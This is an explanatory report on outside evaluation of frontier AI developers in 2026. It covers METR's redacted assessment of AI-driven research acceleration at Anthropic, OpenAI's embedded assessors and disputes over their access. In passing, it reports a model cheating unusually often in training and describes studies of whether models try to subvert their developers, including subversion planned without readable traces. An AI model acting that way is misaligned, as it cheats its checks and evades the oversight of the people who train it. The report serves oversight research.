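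The index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

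The exact number matters because Anthropic has a capability threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

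People who had seen different amounts of the evidence described Anthropic's position differently. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a document saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

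Anthropic's own public and private statements also differed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of its August report but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

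The public statement was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.3. As with the withheld monitoring examples, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. These two cases are a good reason not to assume that missing evidence would have been neutral, but they come from different parts of one company's report, so they don't show that companies generally withhold the less reassuring evidence.

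METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to run its own tests. Its conclusions therefore depend on Anthropic's scores and records, and the interviews that helped METR interpret the scores were also with Anthropic employees.

### When the key evidence is missing

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR says some of the redactions were themselves hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

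These redactions do more harm than similar ones would in a simple audit, such as a count of the cash in a safe, where readers can mostly accept the reviewer's total. Much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have concluded from the same evidence that research was going 1.4 times as fast, or 2.5 times. Without seeing the evidence, that expert can't tell whether METR's conclusion was right.

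Anthropic says the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The best evidence that AI is accelerating research may be a detailed account of how it does so, and publishing that account could help competitors do the same and make the risk worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how many of them the safety argument would justify.

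On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full assessment or the missing information (White, 2026). Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

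Instead of publishing all its evidence or showing it only to METR, a company could also let a second evaluator, a regulator or a committee's technical advisers read it under the same confidentiality terms. The public still would not see the evidence, but a second reading would show whether another expert drew the same conclusion.

Every additional organisation that reads a developer's confidential material might leak it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. By then it had worked with four competing developers on the *Frontier Risk Report*, and holding secrets from several developers makes an organisation a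 more attractive target. Developers can reasonably insist on strong security from anyone they let in. But the risk of leaks is a better reason to control where reviewers work and store data than to withhold conclusions or general evidence from the public.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside reviewers should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra thinks the science is too young for reviewers to act as auditors who verify clear safety claims from companies, which is the role that much of the discussion about evaluators assumes. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method of measuring the risk. Cotra therefore argues that reviewers should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking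 for new evidence.

Published evidence would help competitors, who rarely share safety methods in private, for legal and social reasons, and so learn mostly from what others publish. It would also let scientists outside the industry join the discussion, and they stand to gain less from fast development than the companies' employees do. Everyone could also judge whether a reviewer had investigated carefully or been lenient with the company, which is hard to tell from a verdict alone.

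Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and thinks the Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to the ideal. It published its methods, but not the prompts used to analyse the transcripts. Cotra, who co-wrote it, thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. The November assessment was much further from that ideal, although METR had spent far longer on it. Longer and deeper access may even make the problem worse, because the evidence a company least wants to publish is often evidence that reviewers can see only with deep access.

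Access doesn't guarantee a good investigation either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. The November assessment is not yet repeatable by another team, because Anthropic would have to give that team the same data.

### Evaluators who stay

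Most of these reviews described a company as it had been weeks or months earlier. METR gave its verdict on the July 15 models in November, 16 weeks after that date. If models were improving at twice the earlier rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32. Reviewers also don't see what happens at a company after they leave.

Apollo Research therefore argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access equivalent to an employee's. They could follow training as it happened, notice when a monitor didn't cover a new use, and ask about an odd result the same day. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions. Publishing the evidence helps protect against this, because people outside the company can then spot conclusions it doesn't support.

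In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, but Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on November 16 by reaching agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use.

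| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers; some public findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
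| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |

METR's part is unusually open-ended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample checkpoints from the training run, read transcripts and monitoring records, and design new experiments as it learns more. This resembles the blind searches that have found unexpected behaviour elsewhere, but METR has the advantage of being able to see what happened during training.

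Apollo will examine four claims that OpenAI wants to be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the other three, because finding no subversion in tests or internal records would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan it without leaving readable traces.

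Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests, which could reveal an elicitation gap or a flawed grader that a published score wouldn't show. But the public part of its report can cover only released models. If a test worked well on a released model and failed on a stronger internal one, the public would see only the success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one oversight body would see the failure.

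### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. People now disagree about whether the November agreements keep that promise.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from several researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

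These limits affect what assessors can find. Documents that a company prepares for reviewers tend to describe how a process should work, while messages between colleagues can show how it worked when something went wrong. In the Hugging Face case, for example, an outsider might want to know why the on-call team advised in late June that the run could continue. The approval rule could also discourage the employees with the most worrying information from speaking to assessors, since they would have to let the company know they were doing so.

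Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A rule like this is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also lets OpenAI prevent Apollo from publishing facts that exist only in people's memories. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

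In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access, wrote that its arrangement was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.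 That commitment is less demanding, and OpenAI has plausibly met it.

The agreements may still become what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined, so readers can see where the limits mattered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It is valuable, but readers learn from it only how much evidence is missing, not what that evidence would have shown.

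### Money and dependence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment or from OpenAI for the August investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. This removes the most obvious reason to please the companies, but the reviewers aren't fully independent because they still need things only the companies can provide. METR says developers have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the November work, mostly for data analysis, and OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing.

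Evaluators' reliance on companies for free computing is a smaller worry than the companies' control over access. An evaluator could in principle raise money to buy tokens, but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's unreleased scores. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work on site. Screening for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic, and outsiders might never find out.

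METR's record is evidence against the worry that evaluators will keep quiet in order to be invited back. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and between the two Anthropic let METR begin its deepest assessment yet. But readers see only what METR published, so they can't tell whether it left out or toned down any criticisms.

Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings should not count as an independent check on the training methods it has helped to improve, because a company that helps build a safeguard is badly placed to judge whether it works. Its work with OpenAI may still do more for safety than another critical report would.

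Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules address personal gain, but they can't do much about the company's power to choose its reviewer, set the terms and decline to renew them. A regulator could change that by choosing the evaluators itself or by guaranteeing them access regardless of what they had published before.

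### What companies changed afterwards

METR's reviews have so far had their clearest effect on documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the public version to come to resemble the later one. In May, METR also expected Anthropic to update its section on automated research. Better reports help readers and may improve the company's reasoning. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, before METR had reviewed either version, so these reviews could not have affected the release decision.

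At least one outside warning did not prevent the problem it identified. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but this did not lead OpenAI to set up its July hacking tests so that cheating could do little harm. However, METR had not predicted an attack on another company, and OpenAI already knew about much of the cheating.

Incidents seem to have influenced the companies more than reviews did. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misbehaviour that came to light in the summer. Outside investigators helped explain the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI used their work in its own report, but the attack itself forced the company to respond.

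The November assessment is harder to interpret. It led a parliamentary committee to question Anthropic and, according to NPR, added to concern about AI building more powerful AI. Anthropic accepts most of its conclusions. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow down in September, while the assessment was under way, and the company's private estimates were already close to METR's. METR may have made it harder for Anthropic to describe the acceleration as comfortably below a factor of two, but may not have changed what the company would have done.

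This evidence is limited, partly because nobody can see what a company would have decided without the review. Companies could make a review's effect easier to observe by saying in advance which findings would lead them to delay a model, limit its internal use or stop a training run. The evaluator could then publish whether it had found any of these and what the company did next, even if the details had to stay secret.
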